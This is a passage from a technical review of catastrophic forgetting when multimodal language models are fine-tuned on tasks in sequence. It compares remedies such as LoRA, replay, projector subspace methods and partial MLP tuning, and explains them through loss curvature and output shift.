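They then compared ordinary fine-tuning with five remedies: LoRA, soft targets, mSGM, replay, and mSGM with replay. Soft targets move a little probability from the correct token to all the others, so that training pushes the model less hard towards one exact answer. mSGM combines soft targets with LoRA. Replay stores 1% of each earlier visual task but none of the original text data. The left half of the table below shows results for the smallest Pythia model, trained on all the visual data at once. The right half shows results for a 410-million-parameter model, trained on instructions, visual questions, text in images and object descriptions one after another.

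| Method | All at once: visual score | All at once: text loss | In sequence: final visual score | In sequence: final text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.29 | 7.83 | 0.48 | 7.70 |
| LoRA | 2.42 | 1.69 | 9.59 | 4.36 |
| Soft targets | 10.57 | 2.83 | 0.31 | 10.90 |
| mSGM | 3.36 | 2.68 | 0.32 | 6.32 |
| Replay | not tested | not tested | 3.55 | 7.65 |
| mSGM with replay | not tested | not tested | 10.21 | 2.77 |

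A method that works for a single round of training may fail over several. After one round (left half), soft targets had twice the visual score of ordinary fine-tuning and about a third of its text loss. The paper's headline claim of up to 15% less language degradation probably refers to this result, because the five points saved are 15% of the original text score of 32.61. When the tasks came in sequence, however, soft targets lost more language ability than ordinary fine-tuning at every stage. LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning in the single round but ended well ahead of it after the sequence.

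These figures also need care because each is based on a harmonic mean, which one near-zero test score can pull almost to zero, and because the models are tiny by current standards. More recent work on larger models shows more clearly which language skills are at risk. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) compared six language models with their multimodal versions. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and BoolQ, a reading test, never fell by more than 2.3 points. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, fell by as much as 18.7 points. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 2-Chat also became markedly worse at following instructions after tuning on LLaVA's instruction data.

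Changing the mixture of training data has helped only partly. In *LinguDistill* (2026), training a small model only on language-heavy visual data did not undo its language loss. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) made text-only examples 17% of the training data for models that work in Basque. This reduced the loss, but the models were still considerably worse at Basque text than the original language models.

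Images do not harm language ability when training includes them from the start. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) trained models of up to three billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of text plus between zero and 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks was about the same for every mixture. *More Than Seeing* (2026) also found closely matched averages on 15 text benchmarks for models trained with and without images. So the loss in LLaVA-style models probably comes from adding vision in a later stage rather than from any conflict between text and images.

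### Reasoning and final answers

*MLLM-CTBench* (Guo, Hou and colleagues, 2025) grades a model's reasoning as well as its answer, because a model can reach a wrong answer by mostly sound reasoning, or a right one by luck. Its seven tasks cover mathematics, economics, science, medicine, art and text in images. GPT-4 wrote step-by-step explanations for the training examples, and the tuned model must write out its reasoning before it answers.

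Final answers are scored against the reference by exact match or overlap of wording. A separate grading model scores the reasoning from 0 to 100 on its logic, its domain knowledge and, for most questions with images, how faithfully it describes the picture. Guo and colleagues trained this grader on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of responses and checked it on 630 human-rated examples. Its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.73 to 0.78, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 between the human raters.

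Answer scores fell more than reasoning scores on average. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, the published backward transfer was −6.43 for answers and −3.74 for reasoning. Recalculating both from the per-task scores, with the same divisor of six, gives −7.5 and −3.3. The difference was largest on art questions, where the answer score fell by 18.4 points and the reasoning score by 8.2. On text-only mathematics, however, the answer score rose by a point and the reasoning score fell slightly.

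The published gap for LLaVA-1.5 is even larger, but it probably results from a copying error. On six of the seven tasks, LLaVA's reasoning scores are identical to Qwen's answer scores elsewhere in the paper. Some remedies are also exceptions. With one that penalises changes to important weights, Qwen's reasoning fell by 4.6 points and its answers by 2.9.

Partial credit could produce some of the gap, since the rubric rewards a plausible argument that contains a wrong fact, while exact match gives nothing for a wrong letter. In a regression, a falling knowledge score was the best predictor of lost answers, so some of the loss seems to occur before the last step. These results are indirect evidence about general reasoning because the test questions come from the tasks used in training. Lai and colleagues found that supervised tuning lowered scores on two held-out tests, MMMU and MMLU-Pro. *Hidden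 Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* points out that the standard training loss also does not require a correct answer to draw on the image.

### Models that also generate images

Unified multimodal models can generate both images and text about images, usually with many of the same weights. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* tuned four of them (Chameleon, OmniDiffusion, JanusPro and BAGEL) on seven image-understanding tasks. Backward transfer ranged from −4.7 points for BAGEL to −10.4 for Chameleon. Scores on general benchmarks sometimes changed much more. JanusPro's MMBench score fell from 84.8 to 17.5 after a captioning task and later recovered. Its MMMU score fell from 32.2 before tuning to 15.7. MMMU is mostly multiple choice, and guessing would usually score higher than that, which suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form.

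In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues taught each model to draw 19 specific subjects in sequence, using six to ten pictures of each. They evaluated images of the first subject with Q-Align, a score from 0 to 1 for how well an image matches its description. After all 19 subjects, the score had fallen by 84% to 90% in all four models, including from 0.81 to 0.09 for BAGEL and from 0.46 to 0.06 for Chameleon. By contrast, the ability to draw ordinary scenes, learned in the models' original training, barely changed after the seven understanding tasks, except in Chameleon, which lost about six points.

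Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the small amount of data. With only a handful of pictures, they argue, the model has to store a subject in a small set of weights that serve only that subject, and the next subject overwrites them. An understanding task has a large training set and relies on features that many tasks share. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of pictures. The comparison also exaggerates the contrast, because the figure for generation is a relative drop for the first of 19 subjects, while the figure for understanding is an average loss in points over a sequence of seven tasks. Chameleon's drop was smaller, about 36%, when measured by the similarity between the generated image and the original pictures.

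They also found that the understanding tasks that gained the most from tuning later lost the most. JanusPro gained 1.6 points on one task and later lost 0.1, while it gained 45.8 on another and later lost 17.3. This fits the general pattern that recently tuned skills are more fragile than those from the original training, although larger gains also leave more to lose.

Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) show in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* that this robustness has limits. They tuned Janus-Pro-7B with LoRA on material it handled badly, such as Welsh text, and measured its perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. One round of tuning lowered perplexity on Welsh from 40.7 to 9.6, and the general abilities they tested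 did not decline.

Further training of the same LoRA weights on anime-style images raised perplexity to 4,634 on Welsh and from 12.2 to 230 on general English. When prompted to continue an English sentence, the model produced only blank space. Yet its scores on MMLU and two visual benchmarks hardly changed, because those tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers and don't require the model to generate text. In a second sequence, which began with medical text, the image training lowered all three scores and raised perplexity on English to 1,950.

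Colasurdo and colleagues attribute this to the loss used in image training, which depends only on the image outputs and so leaves the text outputs free to drift. To test this, they added a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's text predictions and those of the original model. English perplexity ended at 13.5, about where it was before any tuning, and the model learned the anime style as well as it did without the penalty. Welsh perplexity still rose from 40.7 to 169, because the original model was poor at Welsh and its predictions could not serve as a guide. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth, without the penalty, left Welsh perplexity at 669, and the model learned much less of the style.

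The missing constraint cannot fully explain the loss, because the same image training did not harm text when it started from the original model, where text outputs were also unconstrained. Something about the weights left by the earlier text training made them vulnerable, but the experiment used one model and mostly single runs, which is too little evidence to identify the reason. A third round of tuning, on medical text, brought perplexity back to 12.1 on general English but only to 40.8 on Welsh, its level before any tuning.

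## Why does learning a new task overwrite old abilities?

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new examples, and nothing in that loss protects old abilities. This explains why damage is possible, but not why it is sometimes slight and sometimes catastrophic. A short calculation accounts for much of the difference. It also shows what each remedy has to change and how much that change is likely to limit learning of the new task.

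### Estimating the damage

Let $\theta$ be the weights after the old task and $d$ the change that training on the new task makes to them. If the change is small, the loss on the old task rises by about

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta+d)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta)\;\approx\; g^\top d+\tfrac12\,d^\top H d.$$

The gradient $g$ is the slope of the old loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, base their account of forgetting on this formula. If training on the old task continued until its loss stopped falling, $g$ is close to zero and only the second term matters. The increase in the old loss then grows with the square of the distance moved and is at most $\tfrac12\lambda\|d\|^2$,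 where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature in any direction.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing both weights by 0.1 raises the old loss by $\tfrac12(100\times0.1^2+1\times0.1^2)=0.505$, nearly all of it because of the first weight. Suppose also that a given increase in either weight lowers the new task's loss by the same amount.

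| Change in the two weights | Rise in old loss | Fall in new loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.505 | 0.2 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Making the first change ten times smaller reduces the damage by a factor of 100 but the learning by only a factor of 10. The damage depends on the total change, so ten of these smaller changes in the same direction do as much damage as the original one. The change in the last row produces as much learning as the first with a twenty-fifth of the damage, because it does not alter the sensitive weight. Stability and plasticity hardly conflict in this example, but they would if the new task depended only on the first weight. Lowering the new task's loss by 0.2 would then raise the old loss by 2, whatever the method.

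### Why training finds the costly directions

In a network with millions of weights, directions of high curvature are rare, and a random change to the weights would almost entirely miss them. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the change from learning a new task as random in this sense, so they expect forgetting to stay well below the upper limit. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that the change is far from random. They trained networks on two tasks in sequence and measured how much of the change lay along the directions in which the old task's loss curved most. Nearly 10% of it lay in the top 0.06% of directions, over 150 times the share expected by chance. The same concentration appeared when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity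 between the tasks' data cannot fully explain it.

Peng and colleagues trace this overwriting to the weights left by the old task. Training tends to produce weight matrices that transmit a few directions strongly and the rest weakly. The new task's signals pass forward through these matrices and its errors pass back through them, so its gradient falls mostly in the same few directions that the old task relies on. They prove a version of this for networks with no nonlinear functions between layers. In these networks, the effect is minimal with one layer and strong with two or more. Their experiments used small image and text datasets, and the effect may be weaker or stronger in a large multimodal model.

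Other experiments also link curvature to forgetting. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained small networks on two versions of a digit task with shuffled pixels, using settings that favour low curvature for both tasks, one of them or neither. Forgetting of the first task averaged 19.4 when neither task used these settings, 12.5 when only the second did, 4.8 when only the first did and 1.6 when both did. The settings used for the first task therefore mattered more than those used for the second. For language models, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) reports that curvature at the end of the first task explained 85% of the variation in later forgetting.

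### Where the approximation fails

The formula holds for small changes, but fine-tuning may not be one. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the error can be arbitrarily large, but argue that the loss of very large networks is well behaved near a minimum. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also treats the formula's accuracy as an assumption that needs testing, since higher-order terms may dominate. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, the estimate matched the actual rise in loss on the old task most closely at the start of training on the new one.

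Many abilities of a large multimodal model were also never at an optimum. Nobody trained LLaVA until its loss on naming CIFAR-10 objects stopped falling, so $g$ is not zero and the first term can have either sign. If the new gradient points in a helpful direction, the first term dominates while the change is small, and the squared term overtakes it as the change grows. This could explain why Zhai and colleagues found that one pass of projector training on CIFAR-100 improved LLaVA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and further passes reduced it.

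Finally, loss is only a proxy for ability, since it also rises when a model merely phrases a correct answer differently.

### What each remedy has to change

A lower learning rate, fewer steps or a penalty on distance from the old weights makes $d$ smaller. The new task suffers if its solution lies far away, but the first part of the move toward it brings the most improvement relative to forgetting, as the second row of the table shows. Training fewer weights often has a similar effect, but a small LoRA update can still be large in a direction that harms old tasks. Reinforcement fine-tuning, in its basic form, has no term for old tasks either. If it forgets less, its updates are probably smaller or lie in directions that do less harm to old tasks.

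Other methods steer $d$ away from the directions that most harm old abilities, either by penalizing changes to important weights more heavily or by forbidding some directions. These methods need an estimate of $H$, which would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with seven billion weights. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) and *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore use the dominant singular directions of each weight matrix, those it amplifies most, as a stand-in. The loss of plasticity is close to zero if the model can learn the new task through directions that do little harm to old abilities, but severe if the task needs a protected direction. Each task added to the sequence gives the method more to protect.

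Replay acts through the gradient of the old loss, $g$, which changes from zero to about $Hd$ once the weights have moved by $d$. After the change of (0.1, 0.1) in the example, the gradient is (10, 0.1), so training on old examples pushes the first weight back a hundred times as hard as the second. Replay thus corrects the changes that most increase the old loss without computing $H$, but only for abilities that the replayed data covers. When tasks conflict, joint training requires a compromise between them, which may be why it scored slightly lower on CoIN than sequential tuning did just after learning each task.

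Parameter isolation sets $d$ to zero for the old weights and stores new learning in added weights. Plasticity is limited only by what the added weights can express, but tasks can no longer improve one another through them. New tasks can still overwrite any weights that all tasks share, which in multimodal models often include the projector.

### How a shared projector causes forgetting

Every image reaches the language model through the projector. If training on a later task changes the projector, images from earlier tasks produce different vectors, which even an unchanged language model may misinterpret. *Progressive Multimodal Alignment for Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) calls this "projector-level forgetting". *CART* (2026) reports that it occurs even when each task keeps its own adaptations of the language model. Retraining the language model on the final projector's outputs largely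 restored performance. The final projector had therefore preserved most of the information the old tasks needed, but in a form that the old adaptations could not use.

Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *The Projector Forgets Too*, measured how much forgetting comes from the projector and how much from the LoRA update to the language model. They trained both parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the six UCIT tasks in turn and saved them after each task. When each task was tested with the projector and LoRA update saved right after training on it, the average score was 77.66. Replacing only the projector with its final version lowered the average to 73.99, replacing only the LoRA update lowered it to 69.24, and replacing both lowered it to 60.86.

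The language model therefore accounts for more of the loss, but the projector's share is also sizable. Restoring the old projector recovers 3.7 points when the LoRA update is the old one and 8.4 when it is the final one, out of a total loss of 16.8. The losses from changing each part alone add up to only 12.1 points, so changing both does extra damage. These shares are approximate because other published figures for the plain sequential model imply that it may come from a different run. The projector's effect also varies by task. Restoring only the projector raised CLEVR-Math from 54.87 to 74.70, close to the 78.31 reached with the task's own projector and LoRA update, but raised VizWiz captioning only from 44.41 to 46.49, far below 61.78.

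The proposed remedy, JoMe, keeps a separate projector for each task, along with the average CLIP feature of that task's training images. At test time, the model doesn't need to be told which task a question belongs to. It compares the new image with these averages and blends the projectors' outputs, giving more weight to those whose tasks have similar images.

JoMe merges the LoRA updates into one. For a given layer, let $X_i$ hold the inputs from task $i$, one per row, and let $U_i$ be the update that task learned. The merged update $U$ minimises

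$$\sum_i \big\|X_i\,(U-U_i)\big\|_F^2,$$

which is the total squared change in the layer's outputs compared with what each task's own update would give. This is a cost of the same kind as $d^\top Hd$, with $X_i^\top X_i$ in place of the Hessian. Each task's update counts most in the directions its own inputs use. The problem has an exact solution that needs only a running sum of the matrices $X_i^\top X_i$, so JoMe can add tasks one at a time without storing old examples.

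The table shows what each half contributes on UCIT. Forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed. The scores just after learning are calculated from forgetting and final accuracy.

| Parts of JoMe in use | Just after learning | End | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.4 | 60.86 | 17.44 |
| Projector blending only | 77.4 | 68.71 | 10.45 |
| LoRA merging only | 75.7 | 70.87 | 5.85 |
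| Both | 74.8 | 74.50 | 0.37 |

The combination almost eliminates measured forgetting, but the 0.37 figure makes it look slightly better than it is. JoMe merges a task's update before its first test, so any accuracy lost in merging counts as weaker learning rather than forgetting. The merged model starts about three points below the 77.66 that tasks reach with their own parts. CLEVR-Math loses the most, ending at 67.37 instead of 78.31. Gao and colleagues also multiply the merged update by three. They say this compensates for shrinkage during merging, but nothing in the least-squares derivation justifies that particular factor.

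### Choosing where the projector may move

In *Projector Subspace Optimization for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning*, Yu, Cheng and Zhang (2026) keep a single projector and restrict how it changes. Their method, PROUD, trains only the projector's last layer, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$ in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The rest of the model is frozen, so a given image always gives that layer the same input vectors $h$. A change $\Delta W$ shifts the layer's output by $\Delta W h$, and the average squared shift over old images is $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top)$, where $C$ is the average of $hh^\top$. PROUD can therefore store $C$ and discard the images.

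Before each task, PROUD computes the gradient $G$ of the new loss with respect to $W$ on 256 examples. It then scores each possible input direction $p$ by

$$\frac{\|Gp\|^2}{p^\top M p},$$

where $M$ is $C$ plus a small constant on the diagonal. The top of the fraction measures how fast the new loss falls along $p$, and the bottom measures how much the old outputs shift. PROUD keeps the best 128 directions, trains only along these with a penalty on the total shift, and adds the result to $W$. This trains about 524,000 weights per task and leaves the model no larger.

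On UCIT, Yu and colleagues compared this choice with others for the same layer. The first column of scores can again be derived from the other two.

| How the last projector layer may change | Just after learning | End | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely | 78.1 | 57.48 | −24.80 |
| Along 128 directions that old images use least | 62.4 | 61.01 | −1.67 |
| Along 128 random directions | 71.5 | 65.40 | −7.31 |
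| Along 128 directions steepest for the new task | 71.2 | 67.89 | −3.96 |
| Along PROUD's 128 directions | 73.3 | 72.49 | −0.93 |

Avoiding everything that old images use preserves old tasks but reduces learning by almost 16 points. PROUD reduces learning by about five points and nearly eliminates forgetting. Even that loss may be avoidable, since joint training of the same layer reached 78.00 on all six tasks together. A single set of weights for this layer can therefore perform about as well on every task as unrestricted tuning does on each task in turn. The difficulty is finding those weights without the old data.

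In another test, they kept the sizes of the penalties stored in $C$ but assigned them to randomly rotated directions. Backward transfer worsened to −23.54, almost as bad as the −28.13 they measured with no stored history, so penalties of the right size help little when they protect the wrong directions.

The method did less well on CoIN, ending at 60.53 compared with 69.43 for joint training of the layer. ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.53 to 67.15 while the model learned VQAv2, a large set of everyday questions about images. When Yu and colleagues made the penalty thirty times stronger for that task, ImageNet ended 11 points higher, but the score on VQAv2 just after learning fell from 62.49 to 60.04. A small shift in the average output can evidently still blur fine distinctions between classes, and $C$ does not capture this because it measures only movement, not its effect on the answers.

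### Can tuning the projector also be harmless?

Zhu and colleagues found little forgetting, which seems to contradict all this, but their model also learned little. When they tuned only the projector of LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks, scores on earlier tasks fell by just 0.8 points and held-out scores by 1.3, while scores on the tasks being learned rose by only 2.3. When Yu and colleagues freely tuned a single projector layer, their model gained about 45 points and then lost much of that gain.

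The size of the change probably explains most of the difference. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ for the projector and took about 3,400 steps over the whole sequence. The default rate for PROUD is forty times higher, and one run takes about 13,400 steps. A projector that hardly changes does little harm, as the squared term predicts, but it also learns little. The models and tasks differ too, so testing this explanation would require tuning only the projector at several learning rates on the same tasks. However, He and colleagues trained only the network that connects BLIP2's vision encoder to its language model, and BLIP2 still forgot a great deal.

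A model can lose old abilities even when it is tuned at a low learning rate. When Zhu and colleagues tuned the projector of LLaVA-NeXT together with its vision encoder, the model learned almost nothing and its held-out scores fell by 13.4 points. Tuning the encoder may have caused the drop, since in LLaVA-OneVision, tuning the encoder alone did much more damage than tuning the projector.

Freezing the projector removes this source of forgetting, and *CART* calls it the natural alternative. On UCIT, this need not reduce learning much. In Yu and colleagues' joint-training runs, LoRA on the language model with a frozen projector reached 79.14, slightly more than the 78.61 from training the whole projector alone. But the language model would still forget. In Gao and colleagues' restoration test, replacing only the LoRA update with the final one lowered performance by 8.4 points.

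## Is the old ability erased or only out of reach?

Putting back an old projector or LoRA update restores lost scores, but only if someone saved a copy. Without one, recovery depends on what happened to the ability inside the current model. New training may have erased the ability by overwriting the weights it depends on. Or the ability may still be there but masked by output shift, a change in which words the model tends to produce regardless of the question.

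An erased ability should stay lost until the model trains on relevant examples again, whereas a masked one should return quickly, even after unrelated training, as long as that training undoes the output shift. If the ability is masked, the model's wrong answers should also be in the style of its latest task, and any method that keeps its output tendencies steady should prevent much of the loss.

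### Lost scores that came back

Zhu and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, a seven-billion-parameter successor to LLaVA. They taught it five skills in turn: picking a bird's species from 32 names, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs and telling the time from a clock face. The model made one pass over about 108,000 examples in total. After each skill, they tested the model on eight held-out benchmarks covering diagrams, charts, documents, science questions and everyday scenes. Before tuning, the model averaged 76.4 on these benchmarks and 43.9 on the five skills.

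They then repeated the sequence with LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows three scores across the training stages. No stage used data from earlier stages.

| Part tuned and score | Untuned | Birds | Counting | Medical | Text | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, language model: held-out average | 76.4 | 76.3 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MLP layers: held-out average | 77.9 | 74.3 | 7.4 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
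| Qwen2.5-VL, whole model: bird species | 81.4 | 93.5 | 0.2 | 12.1 | 92.6 | 92.4 |

Erasure cannot explain the second and third rows. Qwen2.5-VL's held-out average rose from 7.4 to 74.0 after training on fewer than 20,000 questions about medical images, which could not have taught it to read charts and documents from scratch. Its bird score returned to 92.6 after it was trained to read text in photographs. The low point of 0.2 is well below the 3% expected from random guessing among 32 names, so the model had mostly stopped answering in the required form.

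LLaVA-OneVision's held-out scores also rebounded when birds came after counting, so the recovery was not specific to one order of tasks. The recovery was incomplete, though, at 74.3 compared with 76.4 before tuning. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the medical task introduced a milder output shift of its own, but some real loss of ability would also lower the score.

These swings also affect how to read the averages. Tuning the whole language model lowered LLaVA-OneVision's held-out score by an average of 23.3 points over three task orders. The final loss was only 9.5 points in the order shown above, so it must have averaged about 30 in the other two. One of those two ends with counting, so no later task can reverse the damage.

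### Number words in captions

To measure output shift directly, Zhu and colleagues asked the model to caption 100 images at various points during its training on counting. They made a set $C$ of 38 number tokens, including digits and words such as "two" and "twenty". At each position in a caption, they recorded the highest probability that the model gave to any token in $C$. The average over positions and images is the numeric-token bias:

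$$m_j(I)=\max_{t\in C}P(t\mid I,w_1,\dots,w_{j-1}),\qquad \text{bias}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{I}\frac{m_1(I)+\dots+m_{n}(I)}{n},$$

where $I$ is one of the 100 images, $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the tokens of the caption the model writes for it, and $P$ is the model's next-token probability. Most captions need few numbers, so the bias should stay low.

This bias rose sharply after tuning the MLP layers or the whole language model, but hardly at all after tuning only attention. One MLP-tuned model described a picture as "There are 2 photos in the photo." Another captioned a pair of knitted boots as "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." The model could still recognise the objects and their colours, but it treated the request for a caption as a counting question. After the medical task, the bias fell and the model wrote ordinary captions again.

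Across checkpoints and tuning methods, the rank correlation between this bias and forgetting was 0.84. This correlation alone does not prove that output shift causes forgetting, because both tend to grow as training continues. A better test is to block the shift and see whether forgetting disappears.

### Freezing the weights that write the output

Earlier research on text models suggests that the attention and MLP layers in each block do different work. Attention mostly routes information: the query and key projections determine which earlier positions to draw on, while the value and output projections carry their content across. The MLP works more like a memory. For an input $x$, it computes

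$$\text{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a smooth switching function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up projections detect patterns in the input. The down projection then writes features associated with those patterns into the running total behind the token scores, which makes some tokens more likely than others.

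Zhu and colleagues arrived at this explanation after seeing lost scores recover and attention tuning cause little forgetting. It gave them a new prediction to test. If the forgetting comes mainly from changes in what the MLP writes, freezing the down projection should prevent much of it while still letting the gate and up projections learn to detect new patterns.

The table shows the average gain on each skill just after training on it, and the change in held-out score by the end of the sequence. The LLaVA-OneVision figures are averages over three task orders, and the others come from a single order.

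| Part tuned | LLaVA-OneVision: learning | Held-out | LLaVA-NeXT: learning | Held-out | Qwen2.5-VL: learning | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 | +36.2 | −35.9 | +16.8 | −24.6 |
| MLP | +31.1 | −15.7 | +34.9 | −16.3 | +17.7 | −10.9 |
| MLP gate and up only | +30.5 | −2.1 | +28.0 | −8.7 | +16.8 | −4.6 |
| Attention projections | +24.9 | −0.6 | +28.3 | −7.7 | +16.1 | +0.6 |

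On LLaVA-OneVision, freezing the down projection prevented most of the forgetting and barely reduced learning. The gate and up projections contain 3.8 billion of the MLP's 5.7 billion weights, so the number of trainable weights does not explain this result. Attention has only 0.8 billion weights, so its stability might partly reflect its size. But LoRA on the MLP layers trained even fewer, 0.5 billion, and lost 4.2 held-out points in the default order. Freezing the attention output projection as well left held-out scores slightly above their starting point but reduced learning to 14.9 points.

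A layer-by-layer analysis of the token scores also supports this. Most of the change came from the MLPs, especially those in the last four or five of the model's 28 blocks. Training only the first 23 blocks taught the skills about as well as training all of them, with much less forgetting. Training only the last five caused little learning or forgetting, so these blocks may mostly pass on a shift that begins in earlier blocks.

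Zhu and colleagues also compared their two recipes with established remedies. The scores below are for LLaVA-OneVision at the end of the default sequence.

| Method | Average on the five skills | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 43.9 | 76.4 |
| MLP | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| MLP gate and up only | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| Attention projections | 66.6 | 76.5 |
| MLP with distillation | 71.0 | 75.9 |
| MLP blended with original weights | 70.3 | 75.9 |
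| Extra copy of each MLP | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| LoRA on the MLP | 60.8 | 72.2 |

Distillation adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's outputs and those of its previous version, measured on the new task's examples. It constrains only the outputs and leaves every MLP weight free to change, so its success is further evidence for the output-shift explanation. It nearly halves training speed because the previous version has to process every example too. The differences among the better methods are small and were measured on one task order.

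Results were weaker on LLaVA-NeXT, where attention tuning lost 7.7 held-out points and gate-and-up tuning lost 8.7. Some benchmarks fell much further than these averages, with ChartQA dropping from 69.2 to 49.4 and DocVQA from 72.7 to 48.9 after attention tuning. Attention tuning can also cause sharp temporary losses. The model's counting score fell from 60.5 just after training to 9.9 after the text-reading task, then rose to 54.7 after the clock task. On the five target skills, tuning the full MLP gave LLaVA-NeXT the largest net gain at the end, 26.6 points, against 21.9 for attention and 20.9 for gate and up.

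Zhu and colleagues did not test very large or commercial models, or training sets with billions of examples. They report that LLaVA-OneVision began to forget slightly under attention tuning when they added more tasks, such as species classification on a large dataset.

### Stored facts and access to them

Attention tuning learns some tasks better than others. When Zhu and colleagues trained each skill separately, attention tuning gained 15.2 points on counting, close to the 17.8 from MLP tuning. On medical questions it gained 14.4, compared with 26.5 for MLP tuning. A likely reason is that medical questions require new facts, while counting mainly requires better use of what is in the image.

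Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested that distinction on text-only models in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*. They trained a small model with 25 million weights to memorise enough random token sequences to fill its capacity, and to carry out breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring a network of connected points. They then taught it depth-first search, a related procedure, by updating one kind of weight at a time.

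| Weights updated | Accuracy on the new procedure | Memorised information retained |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | about 91.2% | 54% |
| Value and output | about 91.2% | 19% |
| MLP | 90.5% | 28% |

Tuning either half of attention worked equally well for learning, but the two differed greatly in how much of the old ability was preserved. Tuning the value and output projections did even more damage than tuning the MLP. Not all of attention is therefore safe to tune, which is the main disagreement with the advice from Zhu and colleagues.

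The best choice of weights to train also depends on the new task. When the task was memorising more random sequences, the MLP stored 2.80 bits per trainable weight, compared with 2.30 for value and output and 1.54 for query and key. MLP updates also damaged the old search procedure least. The model still predicted 49% of the individual tokens in a search correctly, compared with 23% after query and key updates and almost none after value and output updates. It no longer completed whole searches correctly after any of these updates.

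Peng and colleagues then tested whether lost memories were erased or only inaccessible. They took a model that had memorised random sequences, reset one part of it to random values, retrained the whole model on a tenth of the sequences and tested it on the rest. Practising one random sequence cannot teach another, so any memory of the other sequences that returned must have survived in the parts they had not reset.

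With a light memory load, resetting the query and key projections recovered 42% of the untrained information, and resetting the value and output projections recovered 35%. Resetting the MLPs recovered none. Apparently the MLPs stored the sequences and attention provided access to them. At heavier loads, resetting the attention projections recovered only a few per cent, so access can also be hard to restore.

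A small amount of old data had a similar effect during ordinary training. Adding old sequences equal to 1% of the original set to the depth-first search training raised retention from 19% to 76% after value and output updates, and from 28% to 56% after MLP updates. Much of the damage from value and output updates was therefore to the model's access to the old ability, while MLP updates did more harm to the stored ability itself.

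Results on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model, are closer to those of Zhu and colleagues. After learning to predict the output of computer programs, the model kept 67.2% of its correct answers to factual questions when only its query and key weights were tuned, 33.0% when only the value and output weights were tuned, and 6.8% when only the MLP was tuned. It also learned the new task less well with MLP tuning. But it learned new facts better that way, recalling 92.2% of them, compared with 46.5% with attention tuning.

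So the disagreement is mostly about which attention weights to tune and for what purpose. Full attention tuning did little damage to LLaVA-OneVision, possibly because many of its held-out questions can be answered from the image. Peng and colleagues tested facts that a model has to recall from its weights. Their models were also much smaller and could not process images, so the ranking of attention weights may not carry over to LLaVA-OneVision.

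### Answers with the wrong form or content

In *SEFE*, Chen and colleagues classify forgetting by the answers a model gives. In superficial forgetting, the answer no longer has the required form. For example, the model gives a phrase when it should give a letter. In essential forgetting, the form is right but the content is wrong, which they interpret as a true loss of knowledge.

Training on answers in several styles addresses superficial forgetting, while RegLoRA addresses essential forgetting by adding a penalty to ordinary LoRA. After each task, RegLoRA marks the 2% of entries in each update matrix $BA$ that have the largest absolute values, then merges the update into the model. During later tasks, the penalty pushes new updates towards zero at the marked positions and does not constrain the other positions.

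The final scores on three CoIN tasks separate the effects of the two measures.

| Training method | ScienceQA | VizWiz | ImageNet | Backward transfer, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 54.05 | 20.80 | 41.25 | −28.62 |
| With varied answer styles | 74.45 | 50.45 | 39.30 | −20.26 |
| With varied styles and RegLoRA | 75.35 | 48.85 | 83.10 | −10.45 |

Varied styles restored much of the score on ScienceQA and VizWiz, and RegLoRA added little there. ImageNet showed the opposite pattern, so its losses seem to involve more than answer format. This agrees with the sharp drop on ImageNet that remained under CoIN's second grading. Compared with plain LoRA, the combined method lowered average accuracy just after learning by only about one point.

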